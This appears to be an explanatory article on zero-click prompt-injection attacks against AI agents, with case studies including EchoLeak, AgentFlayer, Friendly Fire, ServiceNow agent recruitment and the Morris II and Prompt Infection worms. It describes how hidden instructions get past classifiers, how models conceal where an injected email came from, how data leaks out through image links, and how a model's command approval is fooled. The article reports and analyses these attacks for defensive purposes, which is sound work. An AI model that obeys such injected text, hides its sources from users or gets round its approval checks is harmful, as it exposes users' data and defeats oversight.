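# Zero-click AI exploits: attacks in which one AI system compromises another without human involvement

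## What counts as a zero-click AI exploit

A zero-click AI exploit is an attack that makes an AI system work for an attacker without anyone on the target's side opening a file, clicking a link or approving an action. The target is usually an agent built on a large language model (LLM), which reads inputs, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, files or a command line. A person often writes the malicious message, but in a narrower class of attacks another AI system writes it or passes it on, and no person acts on either side. The term "zero-click" covers both cases. It came to AI from phone spyware, where it had a fairly precise meaning.

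### Phone spyware and the scoring of flaws

In 2016 attackers using Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group, sent their targets text messages with a link. This was a one-click exploit because it worked only if the phone's owner tapped the link. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, analyzed a later Pegasus exploit that needed no tap. The attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple username to send what looked like a GIF through iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The phone began to process the file well before it showed the message, because Apple wanted animated GIFs to loop and had the phone rewrite each one on arrival. The file was really a PDF with a .gif extension. Apple's software identified the true format and passed the file to a PDF reader with an arithmetic bug, which let the attacker write to parts of memory that should have been off limits.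 The exploit then built a small working computer out of more than 70,000 image-drawing commands and ran its next steps on it.

The owner could not have prevented the attack by being careful, and Beer and Groß saw no protection short of giving up the device. *Exploit archaeology* (2022) counts six zero-click iPhone exploits that NSO customers had used since at least 2017. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) examines another, from 2023, that worked on fully updated iPhones.

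Security teams record the same property when they score software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10, has an entry for user interaction, and CERT/CC's *User Interaction* reproduces its definitions. The older version has two values: "required", if a user must take some action before the exploit can work, and "none". The newer version splits "required" into "active" interaction, which is specific and conscious or overrides a protection, and "passive" interaction, which is limited and involuntary and overrides nothing. A flaw scores highest with "none". Microsoft (2023) extended its severity ratings to AI. It rates an attack that hijacks a model and steals another user's data as critical if it is zero-click, and gives it the lower rating of important if it takes one or more clicks.

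### Why text can hijack an agent

A phone exploit needs a bug. An agent can go wrong with all its software in working order, and the reason lies in how it runs. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long attacks on agents, writes an agent's work as a chain of steps,

⟨p₁, a₁, o₁, r₁⟩ … ⟨pₙ, aₙ, oₙ, rₙ⟩,

in which p is an instruction from the user, a is the action the agent takes, o is what the agent observes as a result and r is its response. An outsider normally cannot touch p. What an outsider can do is supply some of the o.

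Suppose a furniture shop puts an agent on its support inbox. Every few minutes the agent fetches new email, looks up the sender's orders in the customer database, classifies the message as a complaint, a refund request or a delivery question, and then replies or forwards the case. The shop's standing instruction is p, and each fetch is an a. Each email is an o, and anyone who knows the address can write one.

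The model receives all of this as one text when it picks its next action. The shop's instruction, the order history and the stranger's email are all in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. Among its complaints about a wobbly table, the email may contain a paragraph phrased as an order to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. The post gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Developers can put markers round the untrusted text and train the model to favour the operator's instructions. Both measures make a hijack less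 likely, but the markers are themselves more text for the model to process, and nothing in how the model works guarantees that it will treat them correctly.

This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The text or code that carries the instructions is the payload. The programmer Simon Willison and others independently coined the term in 2022, according to an article in *The Economist* quoted in *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025). Willison named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that never let the database treat a visitor's input as a command, and he suspects that LLMs will never have an equivalent. He would rather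 treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that outsiders can talk into misusing its privileges, and limit those privileges.

Whether an attack is zero-click also depends on how the payload arrives. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) classes an injection as direct if the model treats the attacker as its user, and as indirect if the payload sits in an outside source that the agent reads, such as an uploaded document, a file in a search index, an entry in the agent's memory, a web page, or a tool's description. Indirect injection lets an attacker do without the victim's help, because the agent fetches the payload itself. It has also become more practical. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, traces a shift from attacks that needed access to a model's inner workings to attacks on whole agents that don't need it.

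These attacks don't work every time. A model may refuse a request but comply when it is reworded. Park points out in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article for the security company TrendAI, that an attacker who can keep sending emails will still get past a model that refuses nine times out of ten.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a quick test of exposure: an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The shop's agent meets all three conditions because it can read the customer database, receives email from strangers, and sends replies. An attacker can therefore exfiltrate data, or move it to a place the attacker controls, with one well-phrased email and the agent's reply. Any tool that can load an image from the web also provides a way out, since the stolen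 data can be included in the image's address.

The test is useful because removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. A UT Austin course tells students to count them before a run starts and remove one the task doesn't need. An agent that reviews strangers' code has to read untrusted content, so it should run without access to either secrets or the network. Both restrictions are forms of least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task needs. A common way to apply it is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and commands a program can reach. The furniture shop might let its agent see only the orders of the customer it is answering. Willison trusts such restrictions far more than filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

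Adversa AI's *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents* (2026) reports the full combination in 98% of 100 agents in production, which suggests that few agents would pass. The company scored the agents itself and sells monitoring for them, so the figure is perhaps better treated as a hint than as a measurement.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, though, and it misses sabotage, which can be done without sending any data out. Park describes an attack on a ticket-triage agent, much like the shop's, in which a hidden prompt makes the agent encrypt every customer's email address in the database with a key that only the attacker holds.

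Counting a system's abilities shows what could happen to it, but understanding a particular attack requires knowing whether anyone on the target's side had to act, whether a person or an AI system directed the attack, and whether it deceived the model or exploited ordinary software around it.

### Did anyone on the target's side have to act?

An attack on the shop is clearly zero-click when the agent runs on a timer. An email arrives at three in the morning, and the agent reads it and replies with other customers' addresses while everyone is asleep. An agent inside a CI workflow (an automated job that builds, tests or reviews code when someone proposes a change to a software project) can also go wrong with nobody watching.

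The attack is not zero-click if the shop has a human in the loop, meaning that an employee must approve each reply before it goes out. If she clicks "send" on a poisoned draft, the attack took a click, even if it was her two-hundredth of the day and she had stopped reading the drafts. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that in a year of test attacks on working agents, the company's red team exploited no weakness more consistently than human approval, partly by wearing people out with requests. If the human is *on* the loop, only watching and able to step in afterwards, the attack is still zero-click because it needs nothing from that person.

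The disputed case falls between these. Suppose the shop's agent stays idle until an employee asks it what came in this morning. It reads the poisoned email to answer her, and the rest of the attack runs on its own. The dispute is over whether her question counts as human involvement.

Adversa AI defines zero-click as requiring no action outside the victim's normal workflow, so a routine question to an AI assistant doesn't count as a click. Microsoft's red team likewise counts chains with no human involvement beyond the initial call to the agent. The best-known case that tests the label is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, write that it needed no user interaction, yet they also assume an employee who will "at least occasionally" ask Copilot something. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak',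 the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, likewise describes the malicious email as having no effect until a user asks an innocuous question. But Aim's chief technology officer told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Copilot scans email in the background, which would mean that nobody has to ask anything. Field Effect, a security firm, wrote more cautiously that the attack bypasses "most user action".

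Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025) lists the flaw's official score as 9.3 with user interaction "none", but that doesn't settle whether the flaw is zero-click, because the score uses version 3.1 of CVSS, where the only alternative was "required". The newer "passive" value fits a user asking a routine question rather well.

The best argument for the broad label is that a click used to mark the moment when a careful person could have refused. An employee who asks an AI assistant about the morning's mail sees no payload and no warning, and her question is ordinary use of the assistant, just as keeping a phone switched on is ordinary use of a phone. The argument against it is that the attack can't proceed until she asks, which may take two weeks if she is on holiday. The delay can also be deliberate. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) splits such attacks into a stage that plants content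 in an agent's memory or other lasting state and a later stage in which a harmless request activates it. In 1,896 test cases, agents remained vulnerable to this even where attacks confined to a single interaction had a low attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal).

The delay hardly matters for theft from one inbox, but it could matter a great deal for an attack that has to spread before anyone notices. It is reasonable to use "zero-click" in the broad sense, meaning that nobody on the target's side does anything beyond normal use of the system, as long as anyone describing an attack also states what triggered the agent.

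### Did a person or an AI system direct the attack?

In the simplest version, a person picks the furniture shop, decides to steal addresses and writes the email. The email hijacks the agent, possibly with zero clicks, but the agent is the only AI system involved.

Suppose the payload also instructs the agent to copy the same text into every message it sends. The shop's agent writes to a timber supplier, where another agent reads the text in a message from a familiar business partner. If that agent obeys, it infects the next company in turn. This kind of payload is an agent worm, and each step from one agent to the next is a hop. Although a person wrote the text, the shop's agent sent it to the supplier without human involvement. Agents that work together inside one company can be vulnerable to something similar. Microsoft's red team describes compromised agents that claim a false identity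 or inflated permissions to a coordinating agent, which accepts the claim without checking it.

Somebody might instead give an AI system a broad goal, such as collecting customer data from online shops, and leave it to run. The system finds the furniture shop, guesses from the speed of the replies that an agent is answering, writes an email, gets a refusal and tries another wording. In this case, the AI system chooses the target and writes the attack itself.

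In the strict sense, an AI-on-AI attack is a zero-click attack on one AI system that another AI system directs or passes on. The worm and the AI attacker both qualify, but they pose different risks. The systems that carry a worm follow its instructions and do no planning of their own, so a filter that recognises the text might stop it at every hop. An AI attacker can write a different email each time. It could also, with little effort, do the sort of tailoring in *ContextLure* (2026), where the attacker reads part of a harmless earlier conversation between user and agent and builds a single payload around it. A person is involved at the start of all these attacks, so how far AI directs one depends on which decisions the person left to it, such as the target, the wording and the next move after a failure.

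An attack by an AI is not zero-click if the user still has to click something. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tests agents against an attacker model, and one of its five attack types relies on the agent copying a malicious link into a summary, where the user has to click it.

### Did the attack deceive the model or exploit ordinary software?

The Pegasus exploit relied on an arithmetic bug and didn't deceive a model. The furniture shop could be attacked in the same way if an attached PDF used a similar bug to take over its mail server before the agent read the email. At the other extreme, the attacker uses the text of the email to persuade the model to misuse its reply tool, while every component works as its makers intended.

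Many attacks fall in between. Park gives the example of a connector between agents and databases that promised read-only access but had a publicly known flaw, more than a year old, that let commands bypass the restriction. Users had downloaded the connector over 100,000 times. The flaw caused little concern because people were unlikely to enter the commands that triggered it by accident. But an agent may issue whatever commands a support ticket describes, so anyone with an email account could trigger the flaw. EchoLeak also relied partly on gaps in ordinary web filters.

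The difference matters for repairs. A vendor can fully fix a bug in a connector with a patch. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft by prompt injection, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by. After such a fix, the model behind the product might well still follow the same malicious email, but it would have nowhere to send the results.

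## Demonstrations against commercial AI products

Since 2025, security researchers have carried out zero-click attacks on AI products that companies already use. Most of the attacks still involve a person on the target's side, who asks a question, accepts a meeting or switches on an automatic mode. That person's contribution varies a good deal, even among attacks with the same label.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

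EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is one of the most fully documented of these attacks. It targets Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching the email and files they can access and adding relevant passages to the model's context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker has no account at the company and can't query Copilot, but can email an employee. Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the attack from public material, mainly Aim Security's, and did not try to reproduce it.

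Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions, and it would have flagged an email that openly ordered Copilot to send data to a web address. Aim worded its email as an ordinary business request to the employee, and the classifier did not flag it. The email also included an instruction, presented as a compliance rule, not to mention the email in any answer, so Copilot's reply gave no sign that a stranger's message had shaped it.

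The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a work question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. She didn't have to open the email or know it existed. With the email and the documents in the same context window, the model followed the email's instructions and picked out the most sensitive details it could find.

Copilot couldn't email those details out by itself, but it could put a link in its answer with the data in the link's address. Microsoft had anticipated this and used a filter to remove external links from Copilot's answers. The filter looked for links in the usual form of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, where the address comes right after the linked words. It missed links written in another Markdown form, which puts the address at the bottom of the text, like a footnote.

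To remove the need for a click, Aim had Copilot produce an image instead of a link, since a chat window tries to load images as soon as it displays an answer. A content security policy still limited the page to loading material from listed sites. The attacker's server wasn't listed, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it received. The employee's browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server, and the data travelled in the address. At most, the employee might have noticed what looked like a broken image.

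Only part of this chain depended on deceiving the model. The attack went from needing one click to needing none because of automatic image loading, a web feature decades older than Copilot, and an overly permissive entry on a list of approved sites.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them in May with a change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The severity score of 9.3 came from Microsoft. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

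### AgentFlayer and the routine question

Two months later, at the Black Hat security conference, the company Zenity presented attacks on six products under the name AgentFlayer. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter Zenity's researchers sent out that week, sorts them into two groups. In a "1click" attack, the user makes one mistake, such as following a link. In a "0click" attack, the user has no practical way to prevent the harm. This definition of "0click" is looser than one that requires the user to do nothing, because it can include attacks in which the user does something, as long as caution would not have helped.

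The attack on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, is zero-click in the strictest sense. Zenity used an example that Microsoft had published, a customer-service agent at the consulting firm McKinsey. The attacker got the agent to reveal its tools and sources and then to hand over everything it could reach, including the company's entire customer database. Nobody at the company had to ask the agent anything, because its job, like that of the furniture shop's agent, was to handle messages from outside. Zenity found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the open internet, but the newsletter gives no figure for how many it could have hijacked.

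The attack on ChatGPT did require the victim to make a request, though a harmless one was enough. An attacker who knew someone's email address could share a Google Docs file with them that hid instructions in white text at font size 1. The victim had to have connected ChatGPT to Google Drive. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* gives the example of a request to summarise a meeting. ChatGPT then found the file, searched the drive for API keys (the passwords programs use with one another) and put them in the address of an image, much as Copilot had done. OpenAI already checked such addresses before loading images, but Zenity found a way round the check. Zenity also had ChatGPT save instructions in its memory, so that in a later conversation it recommended a malicious software library to a user who wanted code.

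According to Cyber Security News' *ChatGPT "0-Click" Connectors Vulnerability*, the attack also worked if the victim uploaded the poisoned document to ChatGPT. The label "0click" is harder to defend for that version because the victim chooses to upload a stranger's file, which a more careful person might not do. A shared file can appear in anyone's drive without their choosing it.

Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes an indirect injection attack on Salesforce Einstein, the assistant in a widely used system for customer records. The attack worked even though Salesforce had built Einstein to show search results without having a model read them, a design that *Prompt Mines* says makes indirect injection almost impossible. The attacker submitted a support case through a company's public web form and waited for a sales representative to ask Einstein a routine question such as "What are my latest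 cases?" Einstein then replaced the email address of every customer contact with one at the attacker's domain, so the company's mail to its customers went through the attacker's server. Each new address contained the old one in encoded form, which let the attacker identify the intended recipient. The attack worked only where the company had enabled an optional action for Einstein.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports failed attempts more openly than most such write-ups. It describes an attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, through Jira, which developers use to track tasks and bugs. Many companies automatically turn emails to a support address into Jira tickets, so a stranger can create a ticket by writing to support. A developer then asks Cursor to deal with the ticket. The first malicious ticket asked for API keys, and Cursor refused because the request went against good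 security practice. The researcher then replaced "API keys" with an innocent everyday word, and Cursor searched the project's files and found a secret access token.

The researcher then tried to steal dummy cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the computer. Cursor refused several more tickets before one worked by describing what the credentials looked like and where they were, without naming them. Cursor read the credentials even though a setting meant to protect files outside the project was on. But the researcher had turned off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor acts without asking, so Cursor stopped for approval before sending anything. The attack is therefore zero-click only for developers who use auto-run. Zenity says this setting is common because approving every action is exhausting.

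Zenity classified its own attacks on Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as one-click. In one, a user asks Gemini for a supplier's bank details and gets the attacker's account number. The attacker has hijacked the assistant, but no money moves until the user acts on the answer.

OpenAI paid Zenity a bounty of $1,111 and Microsoft paid $8,000. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists both attacks as fixed, meaning "injection we used no longer works", so another wording might still work. Cursor replied within three days that this was a known issue and that users should connect only to sources with trusted content. Zenity said that the other vendors had declined to fix their products, but Google and Salesforce disputed this in SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*. Google said it had recently deployed layered defences against this type of issue, and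 Salesforce said it had fixed the specific flaw on 11 July, before the talk.

In September 2025, after Salesforce had fixed one flaw that let a stranger's text expose customer data, a different team, Noma Labs, disclosed a similar one in the company's Agentforce product. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that the malicious text again arrived through a public web form, this time one for sales enquiries.

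### Invitations, links and forged clicks

In March 2026 Zenity disclosed PleaseFix, a group of flaws in browsers whose built-in agents operate websites on the user's behalf. The main example was Comet, made by the AI search company Perplexity. An attacker sends a calendar invitation with hidden instructions, and the user asks Comet's agent to accept it. The agent opens files on the user's computer and sends their contents to the attacker, while the user gets the expected reply. In another version, the agent uses its access to the user's password manager to steal individual passwords or take over the whole account. This works without a flaw in the password manager because the agent acts within the user's logged-in session.

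Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* says the file theft requires no user interaction, immediately after saying it starts when a user asks for a routine task. The user does slightly more here than in EchoLeak, because Comet's user told the agent to handle something the attacker had sent, while Copilot's user asked about her own work and never chose to involve the attacker's email. Still, accepting a meeting doesn't normally give the organiser access to one's files, so it is hard to call Comet's user careless. Perplexity fixed the underlying problem in the browser before Zenity disclosed it publicly.

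AgentForger, another Zenity finding, from July 2026, required a click. The victim received an email offering a time-saving agent template and followed a link to the genuine ChatGPT site, chatgpt.com. OpenAI's tool for building Workspace Agents accepted instructions in the web address, and The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* explains that it ran them without waiting for the user to confirm. The link made the tool build an agent under the victim's name, connect it to services the victim had already authorised, such as Outlook and Slack, and set every permission to "Never ask".

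The link also scheduled the agent to run every five minutes. On each run it checked the victim's inbox for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and sent back the results. In Zenity's tests, the agent found a database password in Slack and emailed it out. It also messaged colleagues from the victim's own Teams account, asking them to log in on a page the attacker controlled.

A careful employee could have avoided AgentForger by not clicking the link, a protection EchoLeak's victim didn't have. After the click, the employee had no further chance to stop the attack, and the attacker could give the agent new orders for as long as it ran. A company can learn from the number of clicks how an attacker might get in, but very little about how much damage would follow. AgentForger was also an ordinary bug. Zenity reported it on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later by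 removing the part of the web address that carried the instructions.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but it never checked that a person had clicked. Another extension in the same browser could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently. The user had to have installed the other extension, but could have done so months earlier.

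### When a model approves the commands

Coding agents can ask their users before running a command, but a user who wants to leave a long job unattended can't keep answering. Anthropic's auto-mode and OpenAI's auto-review therefore have a model judge each command and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute published Friendly Fire, an attack on these modes.

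The researchers tested four releases of Anthropic's Claude Code, from 2.1.116 to 2.1.199, with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and one release of OpenAI's Codex, 0.142.4, with GPT-5.5. Both tools were standard installations with automatic mode on. The researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and the user asked the agent to test the library's security. The user neither saw nor approved the command that did the damage.

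The agent first read the project's README, the text file that introduces most open-source software. A note there recommended running a script to look for security problems. The script mentioned several well-known checking tools, but it also started a compiled program containing the attacker's code. Compiled programs are hard to read, so the researchers placed the source code of a harmless program beside it under the same name. They had noticed that Claude Code often inspects a program's machine code before running it, so they also copied some text from the harmless source into the malicious program to make the two seem to match. The agent concluded that the script was safe and was part of its task, and ran it.

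Milanov and Khlaaf built the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files weren't part of the original library. In others, Opus 4.8 noticed that the compiled program didn't match its supposed source, which would have given a human reviewer good reason to stop. Both models ran the program anyway. Claude Code did catch a cruder attack, in which the maintainer of another library planted a plain instruction to delete code, but some other agents missed it.

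The attack also avoided a click that most earlier attacks had needed. According to The Hacker News (2026), those attacks mostly used a project's configuration files, which cause Claude Code to ask whether the user trusts the folder. A README does not trigger this prompt.

Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside the companies' disclosure programmes. The brief records no reply from either company. It also gives no success rate and only states that the researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success".

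AI Now concludes that nobody should let an agent read untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary commands, and that governments should reconsider their push to use AI agents in cyber defence. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepted the diagnosis but not the conclusion about defence. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the problem lies in a common but flawed setup, in which one agent handles untrusted data and runs commands in a sensitive environment with only a classifier to restrain it (*Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*).

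The experiment fits his narrower reading better. The Hacker News notes that the command ran directly on the user's machine, without a sandbox. AI Now replies that sandboxes have vulnerabilities too, and cites two that others had found in Claude Code's sandbox, but it didn't try to break out of one. Its demonstration shows that a model's approval is a poor substitute for a sandbox, but not how well the attack would work against both together.

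Friendly Fire begins with a person's request, but AI Now points out that it could also start without one. Some companies have a CI workflow that automatically installs new versions of libraries. If an agent reviews each new version for safety, a poisoned update would set off the attack. The researchers didn't test this, but a month later other researchers reported flaws in automated workflows built on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, the flaws let attackers steal credentials, and all three vendors released mitigations. Google rated its flaw 10.0, the maximum severity, and changed which files its agent trusts when it runs unattended.

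### One agent recruits another

In these cases an attacker's text hijacks a single agent. A finding about ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for internal support tickets, comes closer to one AI attacking another, because the hijacked agent gets a second agent to do what it can't do itself. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni discovered this, and The Hacker News (2025) reported it in November.

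ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find and call on one another. When an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator looks for a more suitable agent on the same team. By default, ServiceNow puts agents on a shared team and makes them discoverable, and Costello writes that many administrators don't realise this.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that reads and categorises tickets and one that can read and change records. He then created a low-privileged user, who could open tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he opened a ticket and wrote instructions in its description for any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it couldn't do so alone. When an administrator used the categorising agent on the ticket, that agent brought in the record-changing agent, which copied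 the confidential text into the ticket, where the low-privileged user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to send data out by email.

The administrator had only made routine use of an agent, but Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of whoever starts the conversation, so the attacker's instructions ran with an administrator's rights. Each agent had a limited set of tools, as the principle of least privilege recommends, but this gave little protection because the weaker agent could call on the stronger one.

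This attack only partly fits the strict definition of one AI attacking another. One AI system passed the attacker's task to another with no person in between, but a person wrote the text, an administrator triggered the attack, and both agents belonged to the same company. The attacker also needed an account there, whereas a stranger can attack Copilot by email. The attack ended after one hop because the second agent wasn't instructed to recruit a third, as it would be in an agent worm.

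ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that this wasn't a bug in the AI and called it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". The attack works only if the agents' tools run without supervision, so a company can block it by requiring approval for the powerful ones, though a person must then review their use.

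### How often the attacks work, and whether criminals use them

One successful run proves that an outsider can use text to reach a company's data. It is weak evidence of how often the attack works, especially because researchers have good reason to reword a payload until it succeeds and then film that version. Zenity's account of Cursor's refusals is useful partly because it includes some of the failed attempts.

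The security company Tenet provides one of the few figures from outside a test setup. Its Agentjacking attack planted a fake bug report in Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software, and coding agents that read the report ran the command in it. The Hacker News gives a hit rate of 85 percent, and Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports Tenet's claim that agents at more than 100 organisations ran its harmless test code. Results from real companies' agents are better evidence than results from a researcher's laptop, but the figures are Tenet's own, and the count of 100 organisations means little without the number that received the fake report and were unaffected.

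Many of the people and companies that found these attacks also sell protection against them. In his article on ServiceNow, Costello recommends AgentGuard, an AppOmni product that he built, and Zenity sells security for AI agents. AI Now has no product to sell, but it argues for a policy. These interests are a reason to discount the more sweeping language, such as Zenity's claim to have compromised every major assistant. They are a weaker reason to doubt the attacks themselves, because the companies with the most to lose confirmed several of them. Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, OpenAI paid for the ChatGPT finding, and Salesforce patched Einstein.

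It is harder to establish whether criminals use such attacks. Microsoft knew of no exploitation of EchoLeak, The Hacker News reported none of Friendly Fire, and Google told SecurityWeek in August 2025 that prompt injection was rarely seen in real hostile activity. Google's statement is more than a year old, and vendors have an interest in saying attacks are rare. Vendors may also be the only ones able to detect them. In ShadowLeak, another 2025 demonstration, a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from the victim's Gmail and send it to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request left from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might never have appeared in the logs of the victim's browser or company.

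## Laboratory experiments in which one agent infects another

Since early 2024, researchers have been testing payloads that, unlike the one in the ServiceNow attack, are designed to keep spreading after the first hop. In a laboratory, they can repeat an attack many times and count the failures, which few of the demonstrations on commercial products did. But they also choose the target, and some of the most alarming success rates depend heavily on that choice.

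### Morris II and the self-copying email

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes tests of Morris II, a worm that spreads between AI email assistants. It is named after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

The worm is a single email containing a jailbreak (wording meant to make a model set aside its restrictions), an instruction to copy the passage into whatever the model writes next, and an instruction to do some damage, with harmless text before and after. Suppose it reaches an employee of the furniture shop, and her assistant stores all her mail and consults it when drafting. A week later she asks for a reply to the timber supplier. The assistant retrieves stored emails that resemble the supplier's message, including the worm. The model writes a reply that contains the worm, along with names, phone numbers and addresses from her other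 mail. She sends it, the supplier's assistant stores it, and the cycle starts again.

The employee takes part twice, by asking for the draft and by sending it. The worm is zero-click in the sense that nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the assistant must store, retrieve and process the message automatically. An employee who reads the draft before sending it would presumably notice several lines of strange instructions.

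Cohen and colleagues built their own assistant, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and searched 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant retrieved 70% of a mailbox, it included the worm 77.1% of the time if the email containing it opened with the first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron, and 19.5% of the time if the email opened with friendly greetings. An attacker who knows where the victims work therefore has a large advantage.

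With 20 emails in the model's context window, about a fifth of the replies and expanded drafts both leaked data and carried an exact copy of the worm. Cohen and colleagues infer that the worm would reach one new assistant for every five emails a user sends or receives. The worm succeeded less often when the assistant wrote an email from a subject line alone, because those subject lines didn't mention Enron.

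They also simulated chains of 20 hops. The model copied the worm and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop, and 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth. These rates are higher than one in five, but the researchers put the worm into the context at every hop instead of leaving its retrieval to chance, so the chains only show how well a model copies the text once it has it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's copying rate stayed near 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell to 64% by the last hop.

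Morris II has a weakness as a tool for theft because its injected text controls what an email contains but not where it goes. The stolen data ends up with whomever the user was writing to. Cohen and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing people. The researchers' filter caught every copy of the worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

### Prompt Infection inside one system

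Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* applied the idea within a single application, where agents pass work directly to one another without an employee having to press "send". A user still makes the first request. One agent then reads an outside document, such as an email, PDF or web page, and passes its output to agents with other jobs.

Stealing data this way requires taking over at least three agents. The first reads the document and passes on a copy of the injected text. The second, which has access to the data, adds customer records to a section of the text that serves as a notepad. The third writes code that would send the records to the attacker.

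Lee and Tiwari tested whether self-copying was necessary by comparing this text with a version that lacked the copying instruction. When each agent saw only part of the history from the agents before it, the version without the instruction rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying version did get past it, though its success rate was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full conversation. With a shared conversation, copying mattered less, and it was a slight handicap for data theft involving more than three agents, perhaps because each agent had to reproduce a long text as well as do its part of the theft.

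The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now long out of date. GPT-4o ignored the injected text more often, but when it complied, it copied the text more accurately and carried out the injected instructions more reliably. The attack was therefore more effective overall against GPT-4o, the stronger model.

Lee and Tiwari also built a simulated town in which agents met in random pairs and talked. Each agent could recall only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the infectious text an average of 1.94, and the infection died out within about three turns. To spread, the text had to manipulate the model that rated the memories as well as the agents that read them. The researchers therefore added an instruction for any model rating memories to give this one a 10, and GPT-4o did so every time. Starting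 from one infected agent, the new version reached all 10 agents in a small town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 20 in a larger one by turn 6.3.

Lee and Tiwari's defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent can tell it didn't come from the user. On its own, it lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. Another defence, marking, uses a special symbol to separate agents' text from users' text. It stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari put underscores between the words of their attack prompt, after which 76% of attacks succeeded. Marking and tagging together stopped every attack, while tagging combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request let 3% of attacks through.

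No attacks succeeded in tests that combined marking and tagging. This result is encouraging but probably fragile, since one round of rewording was enough to defeat marking alone. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated prompts can get past this kind of defence.

### Why a model may refuse a user and obey another agent

A tag helps only if the model treats a message from another agent with some suspicion. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found signs that models trust such messages instead. In July 2025 they tried to get 18 models to decode and launch a program that would give an attacker remote control of the computer.

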